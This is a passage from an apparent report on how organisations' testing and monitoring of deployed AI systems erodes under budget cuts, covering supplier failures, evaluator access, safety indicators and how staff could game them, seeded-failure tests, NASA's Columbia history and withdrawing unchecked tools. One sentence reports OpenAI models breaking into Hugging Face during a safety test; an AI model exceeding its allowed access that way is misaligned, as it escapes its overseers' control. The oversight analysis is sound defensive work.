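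Retiring a model also changes what its users pay. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Terra to users of GPT-5 mini. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) lists the prices per million tokens as $0.25 for input and $2.00 for output on GPT-5 mini, and $1.00 and $5.00 on Terra. Suppose the hospitals' assistant handles 200,000 questions a day, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 300 of output. GPT-5 mini would cost about $80,000 a year, Terra about $256,000 and GPT-6 Luna about $26,000. If a $13,500 test showed that Luna was good enough, the savings over Terra would cover the test in about three weeks. A hospital that has let its testers go will find it hard to run that test, and may end up paying for Terra as a precaution.

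Customers who have fine-tuned a model have fewer choices. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions when it shuts down the base model, and after 6 January 2027 its existing self-serve customers can't train new ones.

### When a supplier fails

In 2023 the Los Angeles Unified School District hired AllHere, a Boston start-up, to build a chatbot called Ed for students and parents, under a five-year contract worth up to $6 million. The district launched Ed on 20 March 2024 and switched it off on 14 June, the day AllHere furloughed most of its staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students* (2024). A district official said that nobody at the district had suspected trouble before that day.

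Ed's software still worked, and AllHere's chief technology officer had stayed on with a very small team, mainly to prevent interruptions to the service. But AllHere had also supplied the chatbot's moderators, and the district, which owned Ed, had none of its own. The district removed the chatbot because nobody was left to supervise it. LAist's *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD’s AI chatbot, fails* quotes a spokesperson saying it would return when the "human-in-the-loop aspect is re-established". Switching the chatbot off was the right decision, and users lost fairly little because the same information stayed available through ordinary menus. The Los Angeles Times' *Carvalho’s big bet on AI imploded at L.A. schools* (2026) reports that officials said they had paid about $3 million, had received what they paid for and had suffered no financial harm.

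A check on AllHere's finances might not have warned the district. Federal prosecutors charged the company's founder in November 2024 with defrauding investors of nearly $10 million, and the founder pleaded not guilty. According to the allegations described in the Los Angeles Times' *A charismatic L.A. educator, a connected consultant and the FBI probe* (2026), AllHere told investors it had earned $3.7 million in 2020, when it had earned about $11,000. The discrepancy allegedly surfaced only in May 2024, after an investor's associate asked the company's accountant for the figures directly. If this is true, investors with millions at stake missed the problem for years.

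The district may have missed a different warning that cost nothing. A former engineering director, whom AllHere had laid off in April, said he had told district officials that the chatbot probably broke their privacy rules. He said it shared students' personal information with outside companies that didn't need it, and that nobody replied to his warning.

AllHere is a single case involving alleged fraud, so it isn't evidence of how often AI suppliers fail. It does show which function disappeared first and that the customer had no replacement ready.

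Monitoring vendors can also close because a bigger company wants their staff. Humanloop (2025), which ran a platform for testing and monitoring language-model applications, announced on 13 August 2025 that it was joining Anthropic and would close the platform on 8 September. It offered refunds and help with exporting data, and customers lost access to their records after the closure. OpenAI gave more warning for its testing tool, Evals, announcing on 3 June 2026 that the tool would shut down on 30 November.

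Losing old test results makes the next retest more expensive, because the hospital has to run the old model again to get a baseline. This doubles the runs from 1,140 to 2,280. If the provider has already retired the old model, the hospital can't get a baseline.

### Contracting out the testing: New York's MyCity portal

New York City's Office of Technology and Innovation meant to build MyCity, a portal for city services, in-house. It told auditors that it didn't have enough staff, so it contracted out planning, design, development, quality testing, implementation and maintenance. The portal's chatbot, which the city has since closed, answered questions from business owners and later from the general public. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), the portal involved about 50 vendors and more than 120 agreements,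 which had cost over $100 million by October 2025. The office had asked for another $80.9 million, mostly to maintain and extend the portal, including funding for 24 permanent staff to replace 16 consultants.

The office paid one contractor $2.5 million under contracts that called for a roadmap, detailed project plans and cost estimates. The auditors asked for these documents repeatedly over many months and received no evidence that the contractor had delivered them. The office replied that it had wanted only a "scan" of existing services and a high-level roadmap, which the auditors say contradicts the contracts. When the auditors recommended adversarial testing of the chatbot, the office said it already did this and sent a one-page summary of a test from 2023.

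The office claimed that the chatbot was over 95% accurate. The auditors divided by the number of questions users had asked, which the office had not done, and got 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. They also reported that 50 of the 70 people who rated an answer in July and August (71%) gave it a thumbs down, while the office put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses. Both percentages could come from the same 50 complaints, because users asked just over 2,200 questions in those two months. Neither feedback percentage is an error rate, because people who rate answers are often annoyed, and a shopkeeper who gets a wrong answer may never find out.

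The auditors' own checks are more informative. They asked the chatbot about business trash disposal and it responded that it had no information, but when they asked again, it gave a detailed answer.

The office rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations, although it agreed that a larger in-house team would build up knowledge and reduce reliance on consultants. The audit is not proof that contracting out caused the poor results, and the $100 million covered the whole portal, not just the chatbot. But an overall shortage of money doesn't explain the poor results, since the office had enough to pay 50 vendors. It could not show the auditors what one of the most important vendors had delivered.

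### Outside evaluators as suppliers

Outside evaluators, paid or unpaid, depend on the developers of advanced models more than most suppliers depend on a customer, because they can't test an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, told Axios that companies grant this access voluntarily and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." A developer that wants less scrutiny can invite fewer evaluators next time.

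Evaluators are funded in different ways. A developer may hire a testing company directly, METR raises its own funds, and the British government pays for AISI. Independent funding removes one reason to please the developer, but the evaluator still needs the developer's permission to test its systems.

Access often comes as a single connection with a cap on use, which several testers share. Suppose the cap allows 200 runs a day. In three weeks, one evaluator can do 4,200 runs and, if none fails, put an upper bound of 0.07% on the failure rate. In three days it can do 600, for a bound of 0.5%. If four evaluators share the connection, each gets 150 runs and a bound of 2%. (The numbers are invented, but testers did tell Axios that they now sometimes get days instead of weeks.)

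The complaints about short windows and caps come from testers, and Axios gives no company's reasons for these limits. On a related matter, it reports one developer's reply to EquiStamp, a company asked for a harder cybersecurity benchmark. When EquiStamp objected to buying unpublished software flaws, the developer answered that its model could find new ones on the open internet. Anthropic and Google both cite the need for computing capacity when they withdraw released models, and scarce capacity probably explains some of the caps on testers too. Security is another plausible reason, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test in 2026. Neither reason explains why a tester should get three days instead of three weeks, unless the developer puts its release date ahead of the test.

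Deployers already have access to the product, so they can usually arrange outside testing more easily, unless the vendor's terms forbid it. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) note that an internal team may have a conflict of interest, while an external one may not get the data it needs. They propose a standard procedure with a scoring rubric, a report template and interviews with everyone from managers to affected users. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing help, and then interviewed six experts. This is early evidence that organisations can use the method, but not that it prevents failures. The researchers define third parties as people outside the team that builds and runs the system, which leaves open who pays them.

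### Contract terms that survive a cut

When the hypothetical hospital had to save $80,000, its multi-year licence was the hardest item to cut, so the hospital cut support and safety work instead. A hospital can protect some safety work by including it in the licence when it signs, which makes that work hard to cut until the contract comes up for renewal. Suppliers don't seem to publish prices for such terms, so the figures below are estimates of what each term costs to provide, before the supplier's margin.

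Notice of changes costs almost nothing. An application vendor can't promise more warning than its model provider gives, but it can agree to pass on the provider's notice within a week and never to switch models without consent. OpenAI already publishes shutdown dates for free in a form that software can check automatically. It also says some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by buying dedicated capacity, with prices available on request.

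Exporting logs is also cheap. The hospitals' assistant produces 2 gigabytes of logs a day, and storing a year's worth costs less than $250 a year at ordinary cloud prices. The hospitals have to keep the exported copy in their own storage, and it should include test results.

A test allowance lets the customer run a fixed number of tests at no extra charge. The contract should state the allowance in runs, because a fixed sum of money would buy fewer runs if the price rose. For example, two retests of 1,140 runs each cost about $4,200 in total for computing. If the price per run quadrupled, $4,200 would buy 570 runs, half of one retest.

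These three terms together cost less than $4,500 a year, or about 2.5% of a $180,000 licence. That doesn't include grading the results, which costs another $22,800 for two retests if reviewers do it all by hand. The contract terms help the remaining staff but can't replace them.

Termination help is the hardest to secure. A supplier that is closing in an orderly way can keep the service running while the customer moves. A bankrupt one has nobody left to do this, so the customer needs to have the logs, the test cases and the right to use the software before the supplier fails. The customer also needs people who can supervise the system, or a way of working without it. Two reviewers for three months would cost about $120,000 at the $10 rate, so for most tools it is cheaper to keep the old way of working available.

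### Buying and monitoring together

Small organisations can share much of this cost. If ten hospitals use the same assistant and split a retest, each pays for 114 runs, or about $210 in computing and one day of a reviewer's time. Together they are also more likely to get a vendor to accept terms that none of them could demand alone.

Sharing alarms helps even more. If reviewers read 1% of answers and catch 80% of the failures they see, about 125 failures happen before they find the first one. Ten hospitals working alone would have about 125 failures each. If the first to find the fault tells the other nine, the total across all ten is about 125, or 12 to 13 per hospital, and nobody has to read more answers. The hospitals can share a description of the fault without sharing patient records.

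Pooling only works for faults that all the hospitals share, such as a change in the model. It wouldn't have caught Mayo's new troponin code, which was local. There is also little direct evidence that pooling improves monitoring. American hospitals in multi-hospital systems monitor their models more, but they differ from independent ones in many other ways.

Pooling also lets one supplier's failure affect every member at once. Los Angeles planned to market Ed to other school systems and share the profits with AllHere. Any district that had joined would have lost its moderators on the same day in June 2024. Ten hospitals could limit this risk by splitting into two groups of five with different suppliers. Each hospital would then have about 25 failures before an alarm, instead of 12 or 13, but if one supplier closed, the other group would still have a working assistant.

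## How to detect that safety work is declining

A hospital that shares alarms with nine others can warn them only about faults that somebody notices. After a budget cut, fewer people look for faults, so the hospital may record fewer of them, and its managers may conclude that the cut did no harm.

### Why a falling incident count can mislead

A fall in recorded incidents can mean that fewer incidents happened or that staff noticed and reported a smaller share of them, and a manager can't tell which from the count alone. Suppose 100 incidents happen in a year and staff record 60% of them, so the count is 60. The next year, after a budget cut, 150 happen and staff record 30%, so the count is 45. Recorded incidents have fallen by a quarter while real incidents have risen by half. The count would also have been 45 if real incidents had fallen to 75 and staff had still recorded 60% of them.

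NASA undercounted in this way before it lost the space shuttle Columbia. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return two weeks later, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on six earlier flights, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), but NASA knew of only four. It found the other two, from 1992 and 1994, when the Board made it review its launch pictures. The shuttle had flown 113 times, and 41 of those flights had no pictures good enough to check.

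Five of the seven known foam losses happened on Columbia's flights, which made Columbia look like the worst shuttle in the fleet. The Board thinks this is probably because NASA had usable pictures of 26 of Columbia's 28 flights but only 14 of Discovery's 30. That may not explain all of it, since foam came off on 5 of Columbia's 26 photographed flights and on 2 of about 46 for the other shuttles, though with numbers this small the difference could be luck.

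An organisation can also lower its incident count by changing what it counts. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has already happened, as Sidhu and colleagues explain, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accepts near misses. A hospital that switches from the wider definition to the narrower one stops counting the wrong doses that nurses caught in time. There is no agreed rule on whether a repeated failure is one incident or many, so a hospital whose AI assistant gives 25 patients a wrong dose could record 25 incidents or one.

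### Pairing leading and lagging indicators

The chemical industry has dealt with this problem for longer. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and the Chemical Industries Association, recommends at least one leading and one lagging indicator for each important safeguard, so that each can be checked against the other.

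HSE gives the example of a site that stores flammable and toxic liquids in 160 tanks. One risk is a leak from a worn hose or valve, and the safeguard is inspection and maintenance. Managers first write down what success means, which here is no unexpected leaks from failed equipment. The lagging indicator is the number of such leaks, including those that hurt nobody. The two leading indicators are the share of safety-critical equipment that works properly when inspected and the share of repairs finished on time. HSE allows at most two leading indicators per safeguard, because managers lose interest in long lists. It also says the management team, not the person doing the work, should decide how far an indicator may slip before managers step in.

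HSE left out a common indicator, the share of inspections done on schedule, because the condition of the equipment is closer to what managers care about. An AI team can't fully copy that choice because shrinking a test can raise a system's pass rate. The team also has to track when and how much it tested.

Relying on lagging indicators alone is risky even where failures are easy to see. A panel that reviewed safety at the oil company BP, quoted in Hopkins (2009), found that such reliance had weakened BP's ability to notice deterioration. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, warns that leading indicators are "not predictive of the future" either.

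When the leading indicators are good and the lagging one is poor, HSE concludes that the safeguard probably doesn't work. When the leading indicators are poor and the lagging one is good, it concludes that managers are probably measuring something too far removed from the real safeguard. The second rule is dangerous for AI because a wrong answer can look normal, whereas a chemical leak is fairly hard to miss. A hospital that cuts its reviewers should expect poor leading indicators and a falling incident count. A manager who followed HSE's rule might then drop the indicator that was giving the correct warning. Before doing that, the hospital should measure how many failures its staff catch.

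### Seven indicators for an AI system

The indicators below cover testing, monitoring, maintenance and suppliers. The triggers are suggestions that each organisation should adjust, since there seem to be no published standards for them.

| Indicator | Formula | Trigger | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems tested since their last change | Systems whose latest full test came after their latest change ÷ all systems in use | Any high-risk system untested, or less than 90% overall | Leave supplier updates off the list of changes |
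| Age of the newest test | Today's date − date of the system's latest full test | Over 90 days for a high-risk system, over a year for others | Rerun a few easy cases to reset the date |
| Share of traffic checked | Exchanges checked ÷ all exchanges, counted separately for software and people | Below 80% of the planned share for two weeks | Switch to a weaker classifier and still count everything as checked |
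| Age of the oldest unread alert | Time now − time of the oldest alert nobody has read | Over two days | Close alerts in bulk, or raise the alarm threshold |
| Open repairs | Open last month + newly reported − fixed | Three monthly rises in a row, or a dangerous fault open for 14 days | Relabel a fault as a known limitation |
| Filled safety posts | Hours people spend on safety work ÷ hours in the staffing plan | Below 80%, or a task that only one person can do | Delete vacant posts from the plan |
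| Overdue supplier reviews | Suppliers whose review is overdue ÷ all suppliers | Any overdue supplier that the system can't run without, or over 10% overall | Move the due date |

Many of these tricks work by changing a denominator or the definition of a term. The simplest defence is to take both from records kept by someone other than the team reporting the figures. The finance department knows how many AI systems the hospital pays for, and the supplier's published notices show when a model changed. A manager should also define a full test in advance, for example as 300 named cases, so that running five easy cases can't update the date of the last full test.

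Each safeguard also needs a paired lagging indicator. For testing, this could be the number of failures in real use that an existing test should have caught. For monitoring, it could be the share of failures that patients or staff report before the monitors flag them. For maintenance, the hospital could count the people affected by faults that were awaiting repair. For suppliers, it could count the changes that staff discovered only after they took effect.

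A leading indicator can change quickly when safety work declines. The hospitals' assistant produces 1,000 alerts a day, and its six remaining reviewers read 600. If they read the oldest alerts first, the oldest unread alert is 0.4 × d days old after d days, so it reaches the two-day trigger on the fifth day. A random review would probably take much longer to turn up a rare dangerous failure.

The six reviewers could instead read a random 600 alerts each day and discard the rest, which is often the better policy. No alert would then be more than about a day old, so that trigger would never go off. But the share of traffic that people check would fall from 0.5% to 0.3%. That is 60% of the planned share, so the hospitals would get their warning after two weeks, which they would miss if they tracked only the age of their alerts.

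Most of these numbers should already exist in logs, staff rotas and contract files. HSE found the same in the chemical industry, and recommends putting them all on one sheet. HSE also warns that collecting the numbers is pointless if nobody follows up when an indicator passes its limit.

### Planting known failures

A seeded test directly measures the chance that monitoring will catch an error. At a hospital, for example, somebody could write 40 answers with known errors, such as a tenfold overdose, and mix them into the monitoring stream over a month without showing them to any patient. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff watch.

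Suppose the monitors and reviewers caught 36 of the 40 before a cut and 24 of another 40 after it. The catch rate fell from 90% to 60%. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a difference between two shares is

difference ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers planted. The result is 0.30 ± 0.18, so the true fall is probably between 12 and 48 percentage points. If the real catch rate had not changed, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The hospital can be confident that its monitoring got worse at catching this kind of failure, but it knows only roughly how much worse.

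The result doesn't prove that the cut was responsible, because the supplier might have changed the classifier in the same month. Tracing each missed failure helps identify the cause. Suppose the classifier failed to flag four of the planted errors both before and after the cut. After the cut, it flagged the other 12 that the hospital missed, but nobody read nine of them and reviewers wrongly marked three as harmless. The problem is then in the review team, and a better classifier wouldn't fix it.

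A catch rate also helps correct the incident count, provided that the planted failures pass through every step that a real failure would. If the hospital recorded 60 incidents before the cut and 45 after it, dividing each count by the catch rate for that period gives about 67 real incidents before and 75 after. The second figure could be anywhere from about 61 to 100, because the catch rate after the cut is uncertain, so the hospital can't tell whether incidents rose or fell.

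Forty planted failures are enough to detect a collapse in the catch rate but not a gradual decline. To reliably detect a fall from 90% to 80%, the hospital would need about 200 each time. With only ten, a drop from nine caught before the cut to six caught afterward would be weak evidence of a decline. Reading 40 planted answers costs at most $400 at $10 a review. Writing them well costs more, because a clinician has to invent plausible errors.

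Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors that all arrive on the first of the month or share a writing style. Someone outside the review team should therefore choose the timing, and staff should know that the tests happen but not when. The planted errors also have to be removed afterwards, or they will be counted as incidents. As with seeded tests of an AI grader, a 90% catch rate on wrong doses doesn't show whether reviewers would notice a new kind of fault, like Mayo's troponin code.

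An organisation that can't plant failures can estimate how many it misses by comparing two sources of reports. Suppose the classifier finds 40 incidents, the help desk hears about 25, and 10 are on both lists. The classifier found 10 of the help desk's 25, or 40%, so its 40 incidents are probably about 40% of the total, which would be about 100. The two lists together contain only 55. If both sources tend to find the same obvious failures, the real total is higher than 100.

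### Audits and staff reports

The people who run a safeguard also produce the numbers about it, so someone else has to check those numbers. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) sorts auditors by their level of access. An organisation's own team can inspect everything, including the training data. A trusted outside auditor usually gets partial access, such as documents and test procedures, and a regulator may get the same or more. Independent researchers and users can only query the system and read its answers, though users may still see failures that never appeared in controlled tests.

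A good outside auditor can recalculate the seven indicators from the raw logs, which exposes most of the gaming, and can check whether alerts that staff closed in bulk were harmless. But if a hospital cuts its reviewers a month after its annual audit, the next audit is eleven months away. HSE adds that auditors may check that the right procedures exist without checking that they work. Auditors also can't easily find out about work that nobody wrote down.

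Staff know immediately when their team skips a check or someone asks them to close a fault that is still there, but they don't see the whole system. One reviewer can't tell whether a missed alert is a one-off or part of a trend, and some complaints that seem to be about safety are about pay or a bad manager. Staff reporting also fails if people are afraid to speak up, or if the only person who understood the problem has left. Reports should therefore go to somebody outside the reporter's chain of command, who must protect the reporter and reply by a set date. AllHere's former engineering director said he never got a reply to his warning.

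A low number of staff reports, like a low number of incidents, can be misleading, because people may be afraid to report problems. An anonymous yearly survey could ask whether people saw a problem and whether they reported it. If 30 people saw one and only 10 reported it, managers know roughly how much they are missing.

### NASA's decline before Columbia

NASA's shuttle programme shows how safety work can erode over ten years while nearly everyone involved believes it is fine.

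| Space shuttle programme | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total workforce | 30,091 | 17,462 | −42% |
| NASA's own staff | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| Contractors' staff | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| Budget, before inflation | $4.05 billion | $3.27 billion | −19% |

The Board says that the programme lost about 40% of its purchasing power over the decade. Its tables imply a loss of about a third from 1993 to 2002, so the 40% is probably measured from an earlier year with a higher budget. Either way, the shuttle lost much more than NASA as a whole, which lost 13%. One reason was that from 1994 the White House budget office made NASA pay for cost overruns on the International Space Station out of its human space flight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large programme. In 1997 alone, NASA moved $190 million from the shuttle to the station. Spending on shuttle upgrades fell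 from $454.5 million in 1994 to $175.2 million in 1999.

When NASA had to save money, it also cut its safety staff, assuming contractors would take over more of the responsibility. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the shortage was hidden because the same person sometimes held two safety posts, and in at least one case three. A count of filled posts would have missed this, so the indicator above counts hours. NASA also had no systematic way to spot trends, and the Board was surprised by how long it took to produce trend data on request.

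People at the Kennedy Space Center warned about NASA's cuts. In 1995 an engineer there wrote to President Clinton that NASA was removing the system in which a government team and a contractor's team checked each other's work. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported testimony by the centre's director, Roy Bridges, that he had warned NASA in 1999 that it was losing critical skills. Shuttle staff at Kennedy had fallen from 2,498 in 1992 to 1,687. In March 2000 an independent team reported that NASA was "one-deep" in some technical areas, meaning that it depended on a single person. By then NASA had realised that the cuts had gone too far, and it began hiring again.

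#### How a broken rule became normal

The shuttle's design rules prohibited the fuel tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the heat-protection tiles, and engineers had to replace more than 300. Engineers said they would have struggled to approve the launch if they had known this would happen. But the shuttle landed safely, and the next flights did too. After the large foam loss of 1983, managers closed the case by repairing the tiles and did not record why the foam had come off. In 1992 one office called a similar loss an "accepted flight risk", while another decided that it was not a safety issue.

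Then in October 2002 a large chunk of foam came off the tank and dented a ring on one of the booster rockets. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing it as an anomaly, which would have required someone to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers instead assigned the tank's engineers to find the cause by December, a deadline that later slipped until after Columbia's final flight. NASA flew that mission and one before it without knowing the cause.

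Each decision looked reasonable because the previous flight had come home. *System Effects*, a study of the Columbia accident and the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger, calls this the "normalization of deviance". Something went wrong on every mission, so foam loss did not look like a signal of danger. An AI team can come to accept an error in the same way when reviewers see it every week. If the team reclassifies the error as a known limitation, the number of open repairs falls but the error remains. A simple safeguard is to list every fault that staff have downgraded, with the date and the evidence, and have somebody outside the team read the list. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board, made a similar point about independence: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins".

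#### How far the comparison goes

The Board asked whether tight budgets had threatened safety and answered that there is "no straightforward answer". It did not conclude that budget cuts caused the accident. A 1994 analysis described the early cuts as a healthy tightening. NASA was also under pressure to finish part of the space station by February 2004, and the effect of that deadline is hard to separate from that of the cuts. Challenger was lost long before the cuts of the 1990s, after a very similar series of decisions about its rubber seals.

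Investigations also focus on organisations that have had disasters. Others may have made equally deep cuts without an accident, but they have not been studied in the same detail. The shuttle's history therefore shows how safety work can decline, but not how often cuts lead to accidents.

NASA had 113 shuttle flights to learn from, while a hospital assistant may answer 200,000 questions a day, so its operators can measure a failure rate within weeks if somebody checks the answers. They can also fix software much faster than NASA could redesign a fuel tank. But failures may be harder to notice, because a wrong answer may not leave a visible mark on a patient as damage does on a shuttle tile.

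### What outsiders can see

Patients, journalists and regulators rarely see any of the seven indicators. They see indirect signs, and each of these can have an innocent explanation.

| Outside sign | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| A safety report is late or missing | The developer considers the release a minor update | Dates of the tests, once published, and whether they came before the release |
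| Outside testers get less time | Better tools let them do the same work faster | How many runs they finished, and which planned tests they dropped |
| An evaluator loses access | Its contract ended, or a security problem forced a pause | Whether another evaluator got equal access |
| Safety staff leave | Better pay elsewhere, or fixed-term jobs ended | Whether people with similar experience filled the posts, and who does the work now |
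| A public tester stops publishing | Its findings have become confidential | Whether developers still report being tested by it, and its staff numbers |

Staff departures alone are weak evidence that safety work is declining. Four of the eight authors had left by the time NIST published its document on monitoring in March 2026, but according to the title page, they did all their work on it while at NIST. Researchers with these skills can easily find other jobs, and some may have come only for a fixed period. To learn whether the work had suffered, an outsider would want to know whether NIST hired replacements and went on to produce the further guidance that practitioners had asked for.

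A shorter test period is also an ambiguous sign of decline. An evaluator that used to do 4,200 runs in three weeks and now does them in three days has lost no statistical precision, but its expert probing has probably suffered, because people need time to read the logs and think of new attacks. Testers who get less time should publish what they had to leave out.

One way to weigh a sign is to ask how much more often it appears in organisations whose safety work is declining than in healthy ones. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer's safety work is in decline. If staff departures happen at 80% of declining developers and 60% of healthy ones, hearing of some departures raises the estimate only to 25%. If half of declining developers fail to publish a safety report for a major release, and only a tenth of healthy ones do, a missing report raises it from 20% to 56%.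 (These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.)

Two signs are stronger evidence of decline than one only if they have separate causes. If the person who wrote the safety reports leaves and the reports stop, the two count as one sign. A reorganisation can also produce several signs. For example, a team may disappear from the company's website and its members may change job titles but keep doing the same work.

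Outsiders can collect some evidence of their own by testing a public product with the same private set of cases every month. With 300 cases, at about $550 a month, they would almost certainly notice a rise in failures from 2% to 10%, but they would usually miss a rise from 2% to 4%. They also wouldn't learn whether the developer had stopped checking, because a system can keep giving good answers for months after the checks end.

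## Restricting or withdrawing a system that can no longer be checked

When an organisation stops checking a system, it can find the money for the checks, limit what people use the system for, reduce the number of cases it handles, require a person to approve each output, pause it or withdraw it. Nothing forces the organisation to do any of these while the system still seems to work, and if it does none of them, the system keeps running unchecked.

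### When an unchecked system is worse than none

Take the hypothetical hospital that spends $280,000 a year on one tool's licence and support and $120,000 on its safety work. Suppose the tool saves staff time worth $600,000 a year, and two faults a year each produce one harmful answer a day until somebody fixes them. With checks, a fix takes 10 days, so there are 20 harmful answers a year. Without checks, the hospital has to wait for complaints, which takes 100 days, so there are 200. If a harmful answer costs x on average, including the harm to the patient, the tool's yearly value is

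- with checks: $600,000 − $280,000 − $120,000 − 20x
- without checks: $600,000 − $280,000 − 200x
- after withdrawal: $0

| Average cost of a harmful answer | Value with checks | Value without checks | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $194,000 | $260,000 | Run it unchecked |
| $1,000 | $180,000 | $120,000 | Pay for the checks, or else run it unchecked |
| $2,000 | $160,000 | −$80,000 | Pay for the checks, or else withdraw it |
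| $12,000 | −$40,000 | −$2,080,000 | Withdraw it |

The checks are worth their cost once a harmful answer costs more than about $670. If that cost is above $1,600, using the tool without checks is worse than not using it. Above $10,000, the hospital should withdraw the tool even if it can afford the checks.

The hospital can only guess at x, the number of faults and how long they would last. If each guess could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the harm could be nearly seven times higher or lower than estimated. At $1,000 an answer, the unchecked tool's $200,000 of harm could be anything from $30,000 to $1.3 million. The range extends much further up than down, so if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about $320,000, which cancels the tool's whole benefit. With checks, the same uncertainty leaves the tool worth between $66,000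 and $197,000. A hospital that stops checking also stops learning how often faults occur, so its estimate gets worse over time.

The benefit is uncertain too. Wang and Wang point out that saved time produces a budget saving only if it changes overtime, staffing or the number of patients treated. A finance department that counts only cash might therefore withdraw a useful tool, while one that counts the saved time but not the harm to patients might keep a dangerous one.

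### Restricting the system

Limiting a tool's uses works best when a few of them cause most of the harm. Suppose a tenth of the uses cause 70% of the harm. Blocking them costs $60,000 of benefit and prevents $140,000 of harm, at $1,000 per harmful answer. The restricted tool is worth $200,000 a year without any checks, which is more than the full tool is worth with them. If the blocked uses turn out to cause only a tenth of the harm, the restricted tool is worth $80,000. The hospital needs to decide what to block while it still has people who know where the tool fails.

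A regulator can also limit a tool's role. Draft guidance from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) would let hospitals use five AI tools on prostate scans for two years, but only as a second reader alongside a radiologist (Yesil, 2026, *UK NHS Pauses Full Prostate AI Rollout*).

Reducing the volume helps only if the remaining staff can check everything. The hospital chain's six reviewers can read 600 flags a day, so they could keep up if the assistant answered 120,000 questions a day instead of 200,000. Without checks, halving the use of the $600,000 tool would halve the benefit and the harm but not the licence and support costs. At $1,000 an answer, the tool would lose $80,000 a year.

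Human approval moves the cost of checking to the people who use the system. If the tool produces 50,000 outputs a year and a clinician takes a minute to approve each one, that is about 830 hours, or $83,000 at $100 an hour. Safety budgets don't record this working time. Approval can catch a lot. Wang and Wang describe a study at UCI Health, an American health system, in which 73 clinicians made 1,804 word-level edits to AI drafts of notes from 200 consultations, about nine per consultation. But approval works only if the approver can recognise a wrong answer, and somebody still has to collect the corrections to notice a pattern.

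A pause makes sense when the hospital knows what it is waiting for, such as a retest or a new analyst. A pause would cost this hospital $15,000 a month in licence fees for a tool nobody is using. If the pause has no end date, the tool has effectively been withdrawn, but nobody has exported the data, closed the accounts or told the users.

A hospital that withdraws the tool mid-contract still pays for the licence. The unchecked tool is then worse than none only if each harmful answer costs more than $2,500, rather than $1,600, so withdrawing is cheapest when the contract comes up for renewal.

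### Three withdrawals

#### A chest X-ray tool in the NHS

An NHS trust with several sites used an AI tool to triage chest X-rays. The tool appears to be the one that Togher, Dean and colleagues (2024) studied, which flagged possible lung cancer so that patients could have a CT scan the same day. *Responsible AI Off-Boarding in Radiology* (Packer, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports an anonymous survey sent to staff two months after the trust removed the tool. The survey repeated some questions from three earlier rounds, and 40 of 187 people (21.4%) replied.

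| Survey round | Replies | Said AI benefits patients | Reported a logistical burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | 45 | 71.1% | not reported |
| Early use | 29 | 65.5% | 51.7% |
| Late use | 53 | 67.9% | 26.4% |
| Two months after removal | 40 | 70% | 35% |

Staff opinion of the tool was about the same after they lost it as before they had it. The rise in reported burden from 26.4% to 35% could easily be chance, since the margin of error on the difference is about 19 percentage points. It is also unclear whether people were reporting the burden of working without the tool or the burden they remembered it causing. The low response rate is a bigger problem, because the real share who agree that AI benefits patients could be anywhere from 15% to 94%, depending on how the 147 people who didn't reply would have answered.

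The 22 written comments are more useful. Some staff felt that patients had lost something or that the service had become less efficient, while others were relieved to have less to organise. Some described the emotional work of dealing with patients the AI had flagged for urgent scans. Only five of the 40 replies came from staff who report on the X-rays. Two of them were disappointed, and one had come to rely on the tool. Nobody asked patients, and opinions can't show whether cancers took longer to find.

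Packer and colleagues wrote their off-boarding protocol for cases where funding, contracts or strategy change abruptly. Its three phases are an assessment before withdrawal, a gradual transition, and support afterwards. Other trusts may need it even as the UK government promises, in *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, similar tools for every trust in England by 2029.

#### A hospital chatbot in Southeast Asia

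The best-documented withdrawal is that of a chatbot at a government hospital with about 2,000 beds. For *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation*, Yeow, Cleland and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people and read the minutes of 19 meetings. Staff used the chatbot, referred to by the pseudonym ChatAI, on their phones to look up rosters, drug information and guidelines. In a pilot in the emergency department, finding out who was on duty took 5 to 10 seconds instead of two to three minutes.

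The hospital launched the chatbot for all departments on 11 December 2023, but cautiously bought only 1,000 licences for 6,000 staff. The first licences went to senior doctors, many of whom had the same information on their office computers. The project team moved licences to junior doctors and nurses, and activations and queries rose fourfold.

Then the chatbot's data began to go out of date. The agency that ran the hospital's IT required its own approval for every upload and couldn't keep up with the requests. Around July 2024 the hospital moved its rosters, the content people looked up most, to a new app that the chatbot couldn't connect to. Many users could no longer find the right person to call through the chatbot and switched to the new app, but the chatbot stayed online for about another seven months.

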